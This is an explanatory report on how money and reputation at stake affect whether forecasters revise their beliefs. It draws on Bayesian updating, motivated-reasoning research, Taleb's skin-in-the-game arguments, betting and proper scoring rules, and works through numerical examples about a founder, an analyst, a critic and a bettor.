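# Skin in the game and motivated belief: how money and reputation affect whether forecasters revise their views

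## What a stake is and how much a forecaster should revise

"Skin in the game" informally means a personal stake in how something turns out. Forecasters often have money, a job or a public record at stake. Scholars disagree about how this affects them. Some hold that a stake makes forecasters take evidence seriously, because they lose something when they are wrong. Others hold that it leads them to believe whatever suits them, or that it changes only what they say in public and not what they believe. The dispute is old in finance and politics and now extends to artificial intelligence, where many prominent forecasts come from people who run AI companies, invest in them or have built a reputation by criticising them.

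We can learn little about how money and reputation affect whether forecasters revise their views until we know what kind of stake a forecaster has and how much a given piece of evidence should change her forecast.

### Four people and one prediction

Suppose a company is developing a new machine, and four people each put a probability on the claim "this product will work by 2028". The first is a bettor with $1,000 to place on either side. The second is the founder, who has spent eight years on the company and owns a large block of its shares. The third is a salaried analyst who covers the company for a research firm and owns none of its stock. The fourth is a well-known critic who has argued for years that the product will never work.

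The bettor has an *accuracy stake*, a gain or loss that depends on whether the forecast proves right. A bettor who expects failure can bet on failure and profit if right. The founder's shares give him a *conclusion stake*, a gain or loss that depends on which answer is true, or on which answer people believe, whatever he himself predicted. If the product works, the shares rise even if he had privately written it off. If investors merely believe that it will work, the company can raise money on good terms. His eight years are a *sunk investment*, meaning money, time or effort that he cannot recover whatever he decides next. The shares can still gain or lose value, so he has reason to weigh them in his next decision, but he has no such reason to weigh the years.

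The analyst and the critic have mainly *reputational stakes*, meaning what a person stands to gain or lose in others' esteem, and in the income that follows from it, by being seen to be right, wrong or inconsistent. For the analyst, this works a little like a weak bet, since clients may leave after a run of bad calls, though they may also leave an analyst who keeps changing the number. The critic's position is more one-sided, because the audience came for one answer and the critic would lose something by switching to the other, even if the switch turned out to be correct.

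The bettor's stake in accuracy can also turn into a conclusion stake. Once the bettor has put $1,000 on success, the payoff depends on that one answer, and changing their mind later doesn't alter the payoff unless they can sell the position or bet the other way. A scheme meant to keep rewarding accuracy therefore has to score each revised forecast separately.

Writers use "skin in the game" for all of this. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) advise people to listen to a forecaster only if the forecaster will lose by being wrong, which is an accuracy stake. They also ask hedge fund managers to be "maximally invested in their funds", which is largely a conclusion stake, and they count damage to reputation as well. *Performance-Related Compensation for Corporate Executives*, an article in The Nation, applies the phrase to executives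 with a large personal holding in the companies they run. A Way with Words' dictionary entry *have skin in the game* illustrates it with a 2008 newspaper report on owners who walked out on their new homes, where the "skin" is money already put into the house. An argument for one kind of stake does not carry over to the others. The prospect of losing a bet may well sharpen a person's judgment, but that does not mean a founder's shares will, since they pay him nothing extra for correctly predicting failure.

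### How far a miss should move her

*Updating* means changing the probability one gives to a claim after receiving evidence. Probability theory prescribes how much to change it, given the earlier belief and the strength of the evidence, and that amount is the *Bayesian benchmark*. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1, four chances for the claim against one chance for its rival. Bayes' rule, in the form given in University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule*, is then a single multiplication:

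posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival claim is true. In *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of a disease that one patient in five has, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4. The positive result therefore raises the probability of sickness from 20% to about 43%, and the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

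The analyst can do the same with her forecast. Say she holds a theory that the company's design is sound and gives that theory 80%. The rival theory is that the design has a basic flaw. If the design is sound, a prototype has a 90% chance of passing a trial this year. If it is flawed, the chance is 30%, because flawed designs sometimes get lucky. The prototype does not pass. Her theory gave that failure a 10% chance and the rival theory gave it 70%, so:

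4 × (0.1 / 0.7) ≈ 0.57

Odds of 0.57 to 1 are about 4 to 7, a probability of 4/11, or about 36%. A single miss should take her from being fairly confident in the theory to thinking it more likely wrong than right.

The size of that drop surprises people, partly because a pass would have moved her much less. It would have tripled her odds to 12 to 1 and raised her estimate from 80% to about 92%, a gain of 12 points compared with the 44-point drop after a failure. Before the trial, she should have put the chance of a pass at 78% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), which makes the small rise likely enough to balance the large fall exactly. If the two did not balance, she would know in advance which way her opinion would move on average, and she should have revised it already.

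Her forecasts of particular events should move less than her belief in the theory behind them. If a similar trial is run next year, with the same chances of a pass under each theory, she should now put the chance of a pass at about 52%, down from 78%. Someone who sees only her published forecasts would see a fall of 26 points, although her belief in the theory has fallen by 44.

The benchmark depends on the forecaster's starting probability and on how likely she thinks a flawed design is to pass. Had she started at 95%, the same failure would have left her at about 73%. Had she started at 80% but thought that even a flawed design would pass 70% of the time, she should have stopped at about 57%. People who watch the same trial and all follow the rule can therefore end up with very different probabilities. In practice, forecasters tend to revise less than the benchmark prescribes. *Tetlock's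 Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's summary of Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, reports that surprised experts moved between 19% and 59% of the prescribed distance, depending on their style of thinking.

### Four reasons for staying near 80%

Suppose the trial fails and the analyst still says 80%. She may hold a *motivated belief*, a sincere belief shaped partly by what she would like to be true. Psychologists distinguish accuracy goals, the wish to be correct, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats the two as separate forces that can both be strong in one person. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* places the motive inside Bayes' rule. The person correctly multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio, but "some goal collateral to assessing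 its truth" shapes how she assesses the evidence, and so the ratio. The analyst might persuade herself that even a sound design would have failed this trial 60% of the time. Her odds then fall only from 4 to about 3.4, and she reports 77% despite applying Bayes' rule correctly. Ambiguous evidence leaves more room for this, because a mixed result is easier to explain away than a clear failure.

Or she may be making a *strategic statement*, a public forecast that differs from her private belief because stating it benefits her. She may privately have dropped to 36% but publish a higher number because her firm sells optimistic research, or because she told clients 80% last month and does not want to look erratic.

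An honest error of inference would produce the same number. Collins notes that few of Tetlock's experts spontaneously asked how likely an event would be if their own view of the world were wrong. A forecaster who doesn't ask this looks at the failed trial, reflects that things with a 10% chance do happen, and never notices that the failure was seven times likelier under the rival theory. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found a more general error in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets: people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. They attribute this to imprecise perception of how informative a signal is, which can happen without any wish for a particular answer. The analyst would then revise too much after a stray rumour about the company and too little after a failed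 trial.

The remaining possibility is that she has good private information and is right not to revise her view. She may know that a supplier shipped a cracked part, which would have made the trial fail whether or not the design was sound. The failure is then equally likely under both theories, so the likelihood ratio is one and she should not revise her view at all. Or she may have separate evidence for the design, such as unpublished test results, that offsets the failure. That evidence would have to be seven times as likely if the design is sound as if it is flawed.

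### Why standing still proves little

All four explanations predict the same public behaviour, so observing it is only weak evidence for any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that forecasters with a motivated belief leave their forecasts unchanged after such a miss 80% of the time, and that forecasters without one do so 60% of the time because of error, tactics or knowledge. The likelihood ratio is then only 4 to 3. By Bayes' rule, an onlooker who initially put the probability of motivated belief at 20% should raise it to 25% after seeing a forecaster not revise.

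People protecting a belief and people trying to be accurate can respond to evidence in the same way, which researchers call the observational equivalence problem. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, imagine two climate sceptics who dismiss a scientific report, one to protect a belief and the other because they want to be accurate but have little trust in scientists. Although they end with the same opinion, the difference matters in practice because only the second would respond to a source they found credible. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, show formally that even an observer who knows a person's belief before and after the evidence cannot tell whether the change followed Bayes' rule without knowing the true likelihoods. Hill (2017), in *Learning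 Together Slowly*, complained that none of the many studies reporting prejudiced learning about political facts had measured every input to Bayes' rule, which left the size of the bias uncertain.

People disagree about whether it is a fault to scrutinize unwelcome evidence more harshly. As Hutmacher and colleagues describe the dispute, one side argues that a person whose outlook rests on long experience may reasonably expect contrary arguments to contain flaws. The other side replies that this holds only if the outlook was reasonable to begin with, and that people choose which sources to trust. On that view, whether the analyst is justified in being harsher on contrary evidence depends on how she arrived at 80%.

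### What would tell them apart

If a founder publicly gives a forecast of 80% for strategic reasons, her private actions will differ from what she says. Taleb and Sandis want forecasters to disclose "what you have in your portfolio" instead of giving an opinion. An anonymous forecast with a payment for accuracy would also work. The portfolio is an imperfect guide because a founder may be barred from selling her shares or may keep them to retain control. If her private bets do match her public 80%, that shows only that she is sincere, and she could be either mistaken or well informed.

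A single case can't show whether a forecaster who held at 80% after a miss had private information, but the results of many forecasters who did so after comparable misses can. About 80% of their theories should turn out to be true if they had such information, and nearer 36% if they didn't. When the information can be disclosed, a quicker check is to show it to a competent person with no stake and see whether that person also goes back up to 80%.

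Motivated belief and honest error are the hardest pair to separate, because in both cases the forecaster is sincere and wrong. The usual approach is to vary what she wants while holding the evidence fixed. An honest error should be about as large for welcome news as for equally strong unwelcome news, and it should persist on questions where she has nothing to gain. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, ran a sharp version of this test. Participants first gave their median estimate of some fact, the value they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source of unknown reliability then told them whether the estimate was too high or too low. Since they had considered both messages equally likely, neither carried any information about whether the source was honest, and a Bayesian's trust in it would not change. Participants nonetheless put more trust in messages that favoured their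 political side, on subjects from immigration to gun laws. Slow or clumsy updating cannot easily explain this, because they had no reason to update their trust at all.

Another method is to ask people beforehand how they would respond to a fact. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, surveyed 2,000 Americans on nine contested issues. Some participants said what they would think if a fact were true, and their answers differed clearly from those of a control group. Others learned that the fact *was* true, and their views were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. Those who failed to revise were mostly people for whom the fact was unwelcome. If the analyst says before the trial that a failure would lower her forecast to 40%, but stays at 80% after it fails, she can't easily claim that she hadn't understood what a failure would mean. She might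 still have learned something else in the meantime that justified staying at 80%. She might also have overstated her flexibility at the start, since Lilley and Wheaton suspect that people like to appear open-minded.

Little and Nunnari instead varied the order in which participants received information. The order in which a Bayesian learns two facts doesn't affect her final belief, but a person who already knows which side she is on may interpret whatever she learns next in light of that side. They found this effect when participants had to argue for or against a ballot proposition, but not when participants learned which party backed it. Among participants who learned which side they would argue only after reading the information, the stated likelihood of voting for the proposition was about 7% higher in the group arguing in favour than in the group arguing against. The gap was nearly 12%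 among those who knew their side from the start.

Those sides were assigned at random, so superior knowledge cannot explain the difference. Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns stakes at random. Most people who found a company to build a product already thought it would work, and some of them had good reasons to think so.

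## The case that stakes make forecasters more accurate

The best-known advocate of stakes is Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability and risk. He argues that people keep making the same mistakes when somebody else bears the consequences. The central example in his book *Skin in the Game* (2018) is people who promote interventions in foreign countries, who suffer nothing when an intervention goes wrong and so, on his account, learn nothing from it. In a talk at Google with the same title, Taleb (2019) gave an everyday example. Restaurants compete for prizes awarded by journalists and other restaurateurs, and most of the winners, he said, had since gone out of business. He contrasted them with plumbers, who have to satisfy their customers and can't stay in business on the good opinion of other plumbers.

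### Three claims in one phrase

Taleb makes three arguments for skin in the game. The psychological argument is that a person who will suffer from an error has a motive to find it. The selection argument is that exposure to loss gradually removes reckless people from the system. The moral argument is that anyone who imposes a risk on others has a duty to share it.

Taleb supports the moral claim by citing Hammurabi's code, which prescribed death for a builder if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. He also criticizes Robert Rubin, who by his account received $120 million over ten years at Citibank while others bore the losses of the 2008 crisis. A duty to share risk could be justified even if sharing it improved nobody's forecasts.

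Only the psychological claim is about whether an individual revises a belief, and Taleb puts less weight on it than his admirers tend to. He calls skin in the game "more filter than deterrence" and argues that people learn rather little from their mistakes, so the system improves mainly by removing those most prone to them. Taleb and Sandis add in a footnote that sharing losses soon stops people who knowingly hide risks from others, but deals with people who have fooled themselves only in the long run, by driving them out. A founder with a motivated belief is in the second group, so even on Taleb's theory, his shares are more likely to ruin him than to change his mind.

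Taleb's examples of good judgment also don't separate the effect of stakes from the effect of feedback. In the talk he counts dentists and weather forecasters as real experts, but not epidemiologists, who in his view get no feedback. A salaried weather forecaster loses little from one wrong forecast, but she finds out the next day whether it rained, thousands of times over a career, and that feedback alone may explain her skill.

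### How a market can learn when nobody in it does

The filter can work even if nobody changes their mind. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved this for a simple betting market. Each bettor has a fixed opinion and follows the Kelly rule, which means staking whatever fraction of one's wealth makes it grow fastest over many bets. The market price then equals the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. After each event, every bettor's wealth changes as follows:

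new wealth = old wealth × (probability the bettor gave to what happened / probability the market gave to it)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with wealth in place of the prior probability.

Suppose Ann always gives a certain kind of event an 80% chance, Ben always gives it 40%, and each starts with $50. The market price is 60%. If the event occurs, Ann's wealth rises to about $67, Ben's falls to about $33, and the price for the next such event rises to about 67%. If it does not occur, Ann's wealth falls to $25, Ben's rises to $75, and the price falls to 50%. The price moves in the direction of the evidence even though neither Ann nor Ben changes their forecast. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 bettors with fixed beliefs. After the event had occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those whose belief was close to two-thirds.

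So people with money at stake can forecast well as a group even if the stakes led none of them to revise their views. The filter also needs many rounds, and a founder may get only one or two in a career. It is also slow to catch people who take rare, large risks. A trader who sells insurance against a disaster with a 1% chance each year has an 82% chance of going twenty years without one, and would look like a good forecaster throughout. Taleb and Sandis make much the same complaint about bankers.

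### Bets as a check on loose talk

Advocates of betting put more weight on motive. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, complained that academics win publications, grants and tenure by persuading their current colleagues, whether or not their ideas later prove correct. He proposed open betting markets on scientific questions. His examples include Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an intellectual outcast in 1930, decades before geologists accepted it. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered a token bet at odds of 1 to 4, implying at least a 20% chance that his theory was right. His opponents would have had to accept that figure or spend money to lower it, rather than just ridicule him. Colleagues who privately found the theory plausible, but thought saying so would hurt their careers, could have profited by betting on it. In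 this report's terms, Hanson wanted an accuracy stake to offset the reputational stake in agreeing with everyone else.

He also gave a real example. Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of weather cycles, had been placing about 25 bets a month with the bookmaker William Hill, at odds based on the official British forecasts. Over six months he won 80% of them, with an average return of over 90% per bet. William Hill was paying for the errors and changed its odds, but the official forecasters, who weren't paying, still refused to take Corbyn seriously. This is one anecdote from an advocate, but it fits the psychological claim well.

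In Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief, because a bet costs an insincere person more than a sincere one. He was responding to a dispute over Nate Silver, whose election model then gave Barack Obama odds of between 3 and 4 to 1. Silver had offered a critic a bet, and the public editor of the New York Times had objected. To answer the worry that Silver would now want Obama to win, Tabarrok suggested that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at the model's odds, choose the side at random, and tell him which side only after the election. Silver would then have no financial stake in who won but a strong incentive to forecast accurately.

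The random choice removes the conclusion stake, but it also removes most of the penalty for a false number. Suppose a forecaster in Silver's position privately believed 60% and published 80%. At the published odds, a ticket paying $100 if Obama wins costs $80, and one paying $100 if Romney wins costs $20. He privately values the Obama ticket at $60 and the Romney ticket at $40, so he expects to lose $20 on the first and gain $20 on the second. If a coin flip decides which ticket he gets, the exaggeration costs him nothing on average. He still has some reason to be honest if he dislikes risk, because his winnings vary least when the published number matches his belief. A critic who thought 80% was too high would discourage the exaggeration more effectively by making him take the Obama ticket.

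Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, publishes his bets and, as he wrote at Econlib, promises to bet on any public statement or retract it. The sums are small. The list in Caplan (2016) includes $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next president, and $20 on whether France, Germany and Italy would keep the euro through 2010. He accepts that one win may be luck, but argued at Econlib (2017) that someone who wins 14 out of 14 almost certainly has superior knowledge. By the time of *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on a statistics blog, he reported 23 out of 23. However, a count of wins means little without the odds. The Ron Paul bet only made sense for someone at least 99.5% sure of winning, so winning it is weak evidence of superior knowledge.

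Caplan also wrote, in Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, that he was sure Tetlock's political experts would have moderated their predictions if they had had to bet real money. He then jokingly imagined a reader asking him to bet on that, and lowered his stated confidence to 75%. It is hard to say whether his belief changed or only his wording. Tabarrok expects bets to improve more than wording, arguing in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that the prospect of betting makes people think more carefully.

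Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's fellow blogger, feared that an obligation to bet would become a tax on ideas, and suggested that people's investment portfolios are their real bets. Caplan, quoting him at Econlib, replied that portfolios are bets on a narrow range of questions that are tightly bundled together. Bundling is also a problem for Taleb's advice to ask forecasters what they own. A founder's shares, for example, are a combined bet on the technology, his team, his rivals and the mood of investors.

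### Why a quadratic score rewards honesty

A scoring rule pays or fines a forecaster according to the probability she stated and what then happened, so it needs no opponent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman's thesis, describes a meteorologist who is paid whatever probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. This obvious design fails because she can earn more by misreporting her belief. If she believes rain has a 30% chance, reporting 30% earns her 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 on average, but reporting 0% earns her 0.70. She maximizes her average payment by reporting 0% whenever her belief is below 50%, and 100% whenever it is above.

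The quadratic score fines her the square of her error instead. Call her belief *b* and her report *q*. If it rains, which she thinks has probability *b*, the fine is (1 − *q*)². If it stays dry, the fine is *q*². *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same expression with the sign reversed, as a reward:

expected penalty = *b*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *b*)*q*²

Multiplying out gives *q*² − 2*bq* + *b*, which rearranges to:

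expected penalty = (*q* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

Her report has no effect on *b*(1 − *b*), which reflects her own uncertainty. The squared term is zero if she reports exactly what she believes and positive otherwise. Honesty is therefore her single best policy. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) calls a rule with this property "strictly proper".

If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance of happening, reporting 30% gives her an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 60% raises it to 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the 30-point exaggeration. If a penalty of 1 means a fine of $1,000, the exaggeration costs her $90 on average.

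The same rule rewards learning. The analyst in the earlier example gave her theory 80% before the prototype trial. If she were scored without seeing the result, her expected penalty would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If she sees the result, she can report 92% after a pass or 36% after a failure, and her expected penalty averages about 0.106. At $1,000 a point, the evidence is worth about $54 to her if she uses it. If the trial fails and she believes 36% but still reports 80%, she should expect to lose an extra $190.

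That gives her a reason to report her belief honestly and look at evidence, but it does not guarantee that she will read the evidence fairly. If a motivated belief has left her at 77%, she will report 77% and expect to do well. She will get no correction from the score until the question resolves. Only experiments can show whether the prospect of a fine makes people reason better beforehand.

### Testing the argument on the founder

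Stakes make forecasters more accurate only if the payoff tracks accuracy, the forecaster feels the loss, the question resolves soon, and the forecaster has no larger stake in a particular conclusion. The founder from the earlier example is a good test because Taleb admires entrepreneurs. He and Sandis list them among the people who bear their own risks, and in the talk he tells young people to start a business.

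The founder's payoff depends on whether the product succeeds, not on how accurate his forecast is. Say his shares will be worth $50 million if the product works and nothing if it fails. At a 10% chance of success, they are worth $5 million to him on average, so he may sensibly carry on while expecting to fail. Taleb and Sandis make the same point about risk-takers in general, who don't mind being wrong more often than right if the wins are large enough. In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to Tetlock and colleagues, Taleb objects to treating trading records like points in a soccer game. The objection is fair, but it also means a founder's profits are poor evidence that his probabilities are accurate.

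Accurate beliefs help the founder make decisions. If a failed trial reveals a flaw he can fix, believing the result early makes his shares worth more. This is probably the best argument for trusting founders to face evidence, but it applies mainly to problems they can fix. If the evidence shows that nothing will make the product work by 2028, believing it may spare him some wasted years but won't preserve the value of his shares.

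How much of the loss a founder feels depends on how he is invested. A founder who put in his savings could lose them, while one who draws a salary from investors' money and holds stock options would mainly lose a hoped-for gain. *Misunderstanding "Skin in the Game"* notes that the technology industry uses the phrase for this second kind of incentive, which is not what Taleb meant. Taleb argues in his book that many venture-funded founders lack true skin in the game because they aim to cash out.

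A forecast for 2028 may also take years to resolve. Hanson argues that a bettor need not wait that long, because she can sell her bet once other people adopt her view. He concedes that on questions lasting decades the reward for being right may be too small to keep informed traders in the market. Resale also makes the payoff depend on what others believe at the time of the sale, so a founder who can sell shares before 2028 profits from persuading buyers, whether or not his forecast is right.

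The founder fails the remaining condition most clearly. Suppose he believes 30%, faces the $1,000 quadratic fine, and gains $6 in easier fundraising for each percentage point of confidence he expresses. His best report is 60%, because the extra 30 points bring in $180 and add $90 in expected fines. A founder raising millions has far more than $6 a point at stake, so a bet on Caplan's scale would barely affect what he says. Hanson suggests that a cold-fusion company could bet against cold fusion as insurance, leaving its own ability to develop the technology as its main risk. That would shrink the conclusion stake, but an onlooker could not tell whether the founder was insuring himself or had lost faith in cold fusion.

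Hanson and Taleb both concede that stakes can work against accuracy. Hanson accepts that people who have bet on one side will become biased toward it and resist mounting evidence, but replies that academia already has this problem and that impartial jurors can settle most questions. Taleb and Sandis acknowledge research showing that overconfident chief executives invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk because they have skin in the game. They answer that the skin-in-the-game rule is necessary but may not be sufficient, and that executives who understand risk poorly are more likely to be ruined, though other people may have spent years acting on their forecasts by then.

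## The case that stakes distort belief

When the novelist Upton Sinclair ran for governor of California in 1934, he used to tell audiences: "It is difficult to get a man to understand something ..." O'Toole (2017), in *Quote*, found this wording in Sinclair's own account of the campaign, printed in the San Francisco Chronicle on 11 December 1934. WIST (2020), an online collection of quotations, places it in chapter 20 of the 1935 book version and notes that people often credit it to H. L. Mencken.

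O'Toole also found a similar complaint in a 1922 book by C. E. M. Joad, in which a character says that a parson won't admit an agnostic's arguments because his salary depends on not being refuted. Joad's parson may privately accept the arguments but keep quiet, which would be a strategic statement. Sinclair's man has failed to understand, so his salary, a conclusion stake, has changed what he believes. Taleb and Hanson both concede that stakes can change beliefs. Nobody can simply decide to believe whatever pays best, so how stakes do this needs explaining.

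### Wanting a conclusion is not enough

The standard psychological account is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational, and adopt it only if they find a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. But their search for that justification is biased, because they recall facts and rules that support the conclusion they want and don't notice that they would have recalled different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion.

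One of her own experiments, with William Klein, shows both the bias and its limit. People who expected to play a history trivia game watched a man answer every sample question correctly. They rated him better at history if they expected him to be their partner than if they expected to play against him. The future opponents also thought that luck mattered more in the game and that the average student was better at it, which made his score less impressive. But even they rated him above average. Similarly, a founder whose prototype fails a trial may persuade himself that the trial was unfair, but not that the prototype passed.

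Kunda also reviewed experiments in which people had a reason to be accurate and no preferred answer. People who expected to have to justify their judgments made fewer of several common errors, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. If the same holds for money, a financial stake in accuracy helps most when forecasters have it before the trial result arrives.

### Why a belief can be worth having

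In standard economics, information can never hurt a person who is deciding alone, because she can always ignore it. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, argue that people nevertheless avoid or distort information because they value some beliefs for reasons besides accuracy. A hopeful belief is pleasant, it can help a person persist with a long project, and sincere confidence makes her better at convincing others. All three reasons apply to a founder, who has years of work ahead and investors to persuade.

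In their model, a person first receives news, then acts and lives with her expectations for a while, and finally learns the truth. Denying bad news makes the wait more pleasant than accepting it would, but it leads to worse decisions, and she faces the consequences at the end. With a forecast about 2028, she has a long time to enjoy the hope before she learns the truth.

The more a person has tied up in an outcome, the more tempted they are to deny bad news about it, a pattern called "stakes-dependent beliefs". "Sunk" capital here means things like a house or specialised skills, which are hard to sell and will be worth more if the news turns out well. The founder's shares count as sunk capital in this sense, but his eight years of past work do not.

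Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from the same pleasure in looking forward and ask which beliefs would give a person the highest average well-being over a lifetime. They find that these beliefs are usually somewhat optimistic. Suppose an investor holds the best portfolio given accurate beliefs. If she becomes slightly too hopeful about one asset, she buys slightly too much of it, but a small change from the best portfolio does almost no harm. The gain in hope is proportional to the bias, so it is much larger than the harm while the bias is small. They assume that an unconscious process makes this trade-off, and that the investor doesn't know her beliefs are biased.

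Putting money at risk doesn't remove the bias in this theory. In one example, identical investors trade an asset that has a 75% chance of paying off. In equilibrium, 78% of them believe the chance is 82% and buy, the other 22% believe it is 38% and bet against it, and nobody believes the true figure. The pessimists have as much reason to enjoy their belief as the optimists, because they profit if the asset falls.

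### A simplified formula

A much simpler formula illustrates the trade-off. It is not taken from either paper, though Brunnermeier and Parker mention that one could add a penalty for beliefs that stray far from reality. Suppose the evidence supports a probability *p*, and the person ends up with the belief *q* that maximises:

*S·q* − (*A*/2)(*q* − *p*)²

*S* is what she gains from each unit of extra confidence, in hope, motivation or power to persuade. *A* measures how steeply the costs rise as her belief moves away from the evidence. Those costs include bad decisions, lost bets and the effort of finding a justification. Raising *q* a little brings a gain at the rate *S* and a cost at the rate *A*(*q* − *p*). The best belief is where the two rates are equal:

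*q* = *p* + *S*/*A*

With *p* = 0.3 and *S* = 2, the belief is 0.5 when *A* is 10 and 0.35 when *A* is 40. In the first case, moving from 0.30 to 0.31 gains 0.02 and costs only 0.0005, which is Brunnermeier and Parker's point about small biases. (If the formula gives a number above 1 or below 0, the belief stops there.)

An accuracy stake raises *A*. If a forecaster honestly reports *q* when the evidence supports *p*, a quadratic fine costs her an extra *F*(*q* − *p*)² on average, where *F* is the largest possible fine. That adds 2*F* to *A*, so a maximum fine of 15 in these units would raise *A* from 10 to 40 and lower her belief from 0.5 to 0.35. But a forecaster who sincerely believes 0.5 doesn't expect this extra cost, so the fine corrects her only if the process that forms her beliefs responds to costs she is unaware of. Brunnermeier and Parker speculate that people start out hopeful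 and think harder when a mistake would be expensive.

The founder's shares raise *S*, because each extra point of confidence is worth more to him. If he has decisions to make, they also raise *A*, because a mistake costs him more. If both double, his belief doesn't change, so a larger conclusion stake does not always mean a larger bias. The formula predicts the largest bias in someone with a large stake in the answer and no decisions to make, such as an investor who can't sell.

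The effect of a reputational stake depends on the audience. Clients who check an analyst's record raise her *A*. A critic whose followers want to hear that the product will fail has a negative *S*. With *S* = −2 and *A* = 10, he puts the product's chance of success at 10% when the evidence supports 30%. Even a reward for seeming truthful can encourage falsehoods if the audience has motivated beliefs. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2023) reports an experiment in which some participants earned money when readers rated their political messages as truthful. They sent false messages 7.3 percentage points more often than unpaid participants, mainly when the falsehood suited the reader's party. Although the experiment measured what people said rather than what they believed, it shows that a reward for being thought right is not an accuracy stake.

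A sunk investment may affect *S*, though it shouldn't. Kunda concluded from decades of research that people who have freely done something they later have reason to regret change their attitudes so as not to feel like fools. Eight years spent on a hopeless product would give the founder a strong reason to feel like one, and the wish to avoid that feeling is one explanation for escalation of commitment. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute over whether material incentives bias reasoning by themselves or only when they involve a person's identity. If they do so only through identity, a passive investor with the same shares as the founder should be less biased.

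The formula also shows that an analyst can be too optimistic and still revise fully. Suppose the probability supported by the evidence falls from 80% to 36%, as in the prototype example, and *S*/*A* is always 0.05. Her belief then falls from 85% to 41%. Both figures are too high, but she has revised by the full 44 points. For her to revise too little, bad news has to raise *S* or lower *A*. If she needs no reassurance at 80% but *S*/*A* jumps to 0.2 after the failure, her belief falls only to 56%.

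In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people start out optimistic and then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Bénabou and Tirole instead predict that people respond properly to good news but too weakly to bad news. If a founder keeps missing targets, the first theory implies that he was too optimistic from the start, while the second implies that the gap between his belief and the evidence grows as the failures accumulate.

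### How a wanted belief survives

The simplest way to protect a belief is to avoid evidence that might change it. Bénabou and Tirole note that many people at risk of Huntington's disease or HIV refuse a test even when it is free, accurate and anonymous. Investors check their portfolios online much more often on days when the market is up. A founder can likewise keep postponing a decisive trial. He is right to stay at 80% while he has no new evidence, so any error lies in his choice to avoid it.

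Once people have seen evidence, they can judge it more harshly if it is unwelcome. Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Heavy and light consumers did not differ in this way among the men, whose earlier opinions about caffeine were presumably similar to the women's. It is therefore hard to explain the women's reaction by their earlier opinions alone.

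She also described an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies with opposite findings. Each side criticized the methods of the study it disliked, often on respectable grounds such as sample size. In a follow-up, telling people to be objective did not help, but asking them how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result removed the bias. They seem to have been biased less because they didn't care about accuracy than because they hadn't thought to ask themselves that question.

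People also tend to remember their past performance as better than it was. In an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe, Chew and colleagues gave people four questions from an intelligence test. Two months later, the researchers showed them the same questions with the answers, along with two new ones, and paid them to recall how they had done. People were six times as likely to remember a wrong answer as right as they were to remember a right answer as wrong. For the questions they had never seen, 56% "remembered" answering correctly and 9% incorrectly. A forecaster who relies on memory for her track record will probably think it better than it is.

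A forecaster can also keep her prediction but reinterpret it. According to Kunda, people are more likely to rate themselves above average on vague traits, such as sensitivity, than on clear ones, and the tendency weakens when researchers supply a definition. "This product will work by 2028" is also vague. It could mean that customers are buying the product, or that one machine ran for an afternoon in a laboratory. Forecasters can reinterpret misses too, and people often say "we nearly made it" after a failed forecast. Kunda cites a study of sports fans who lost faith in their team after a plain defeat, but recovered it when reminded of a fluke that might have decided the game. The fans may have had different opinions of the teams beforehand, so the study is only suggestive.

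Intelligence may not protect people much from distorted beliefs. In studies by Dan Kahan and colleagues that Bénabou and Tirole cite, people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy made fewer self-serving errors on neutral questions but more on charged ones, such as climate change and gun control. This fits Kunda's account, because a clever person can find a better justification.

### How denial spreads through a company

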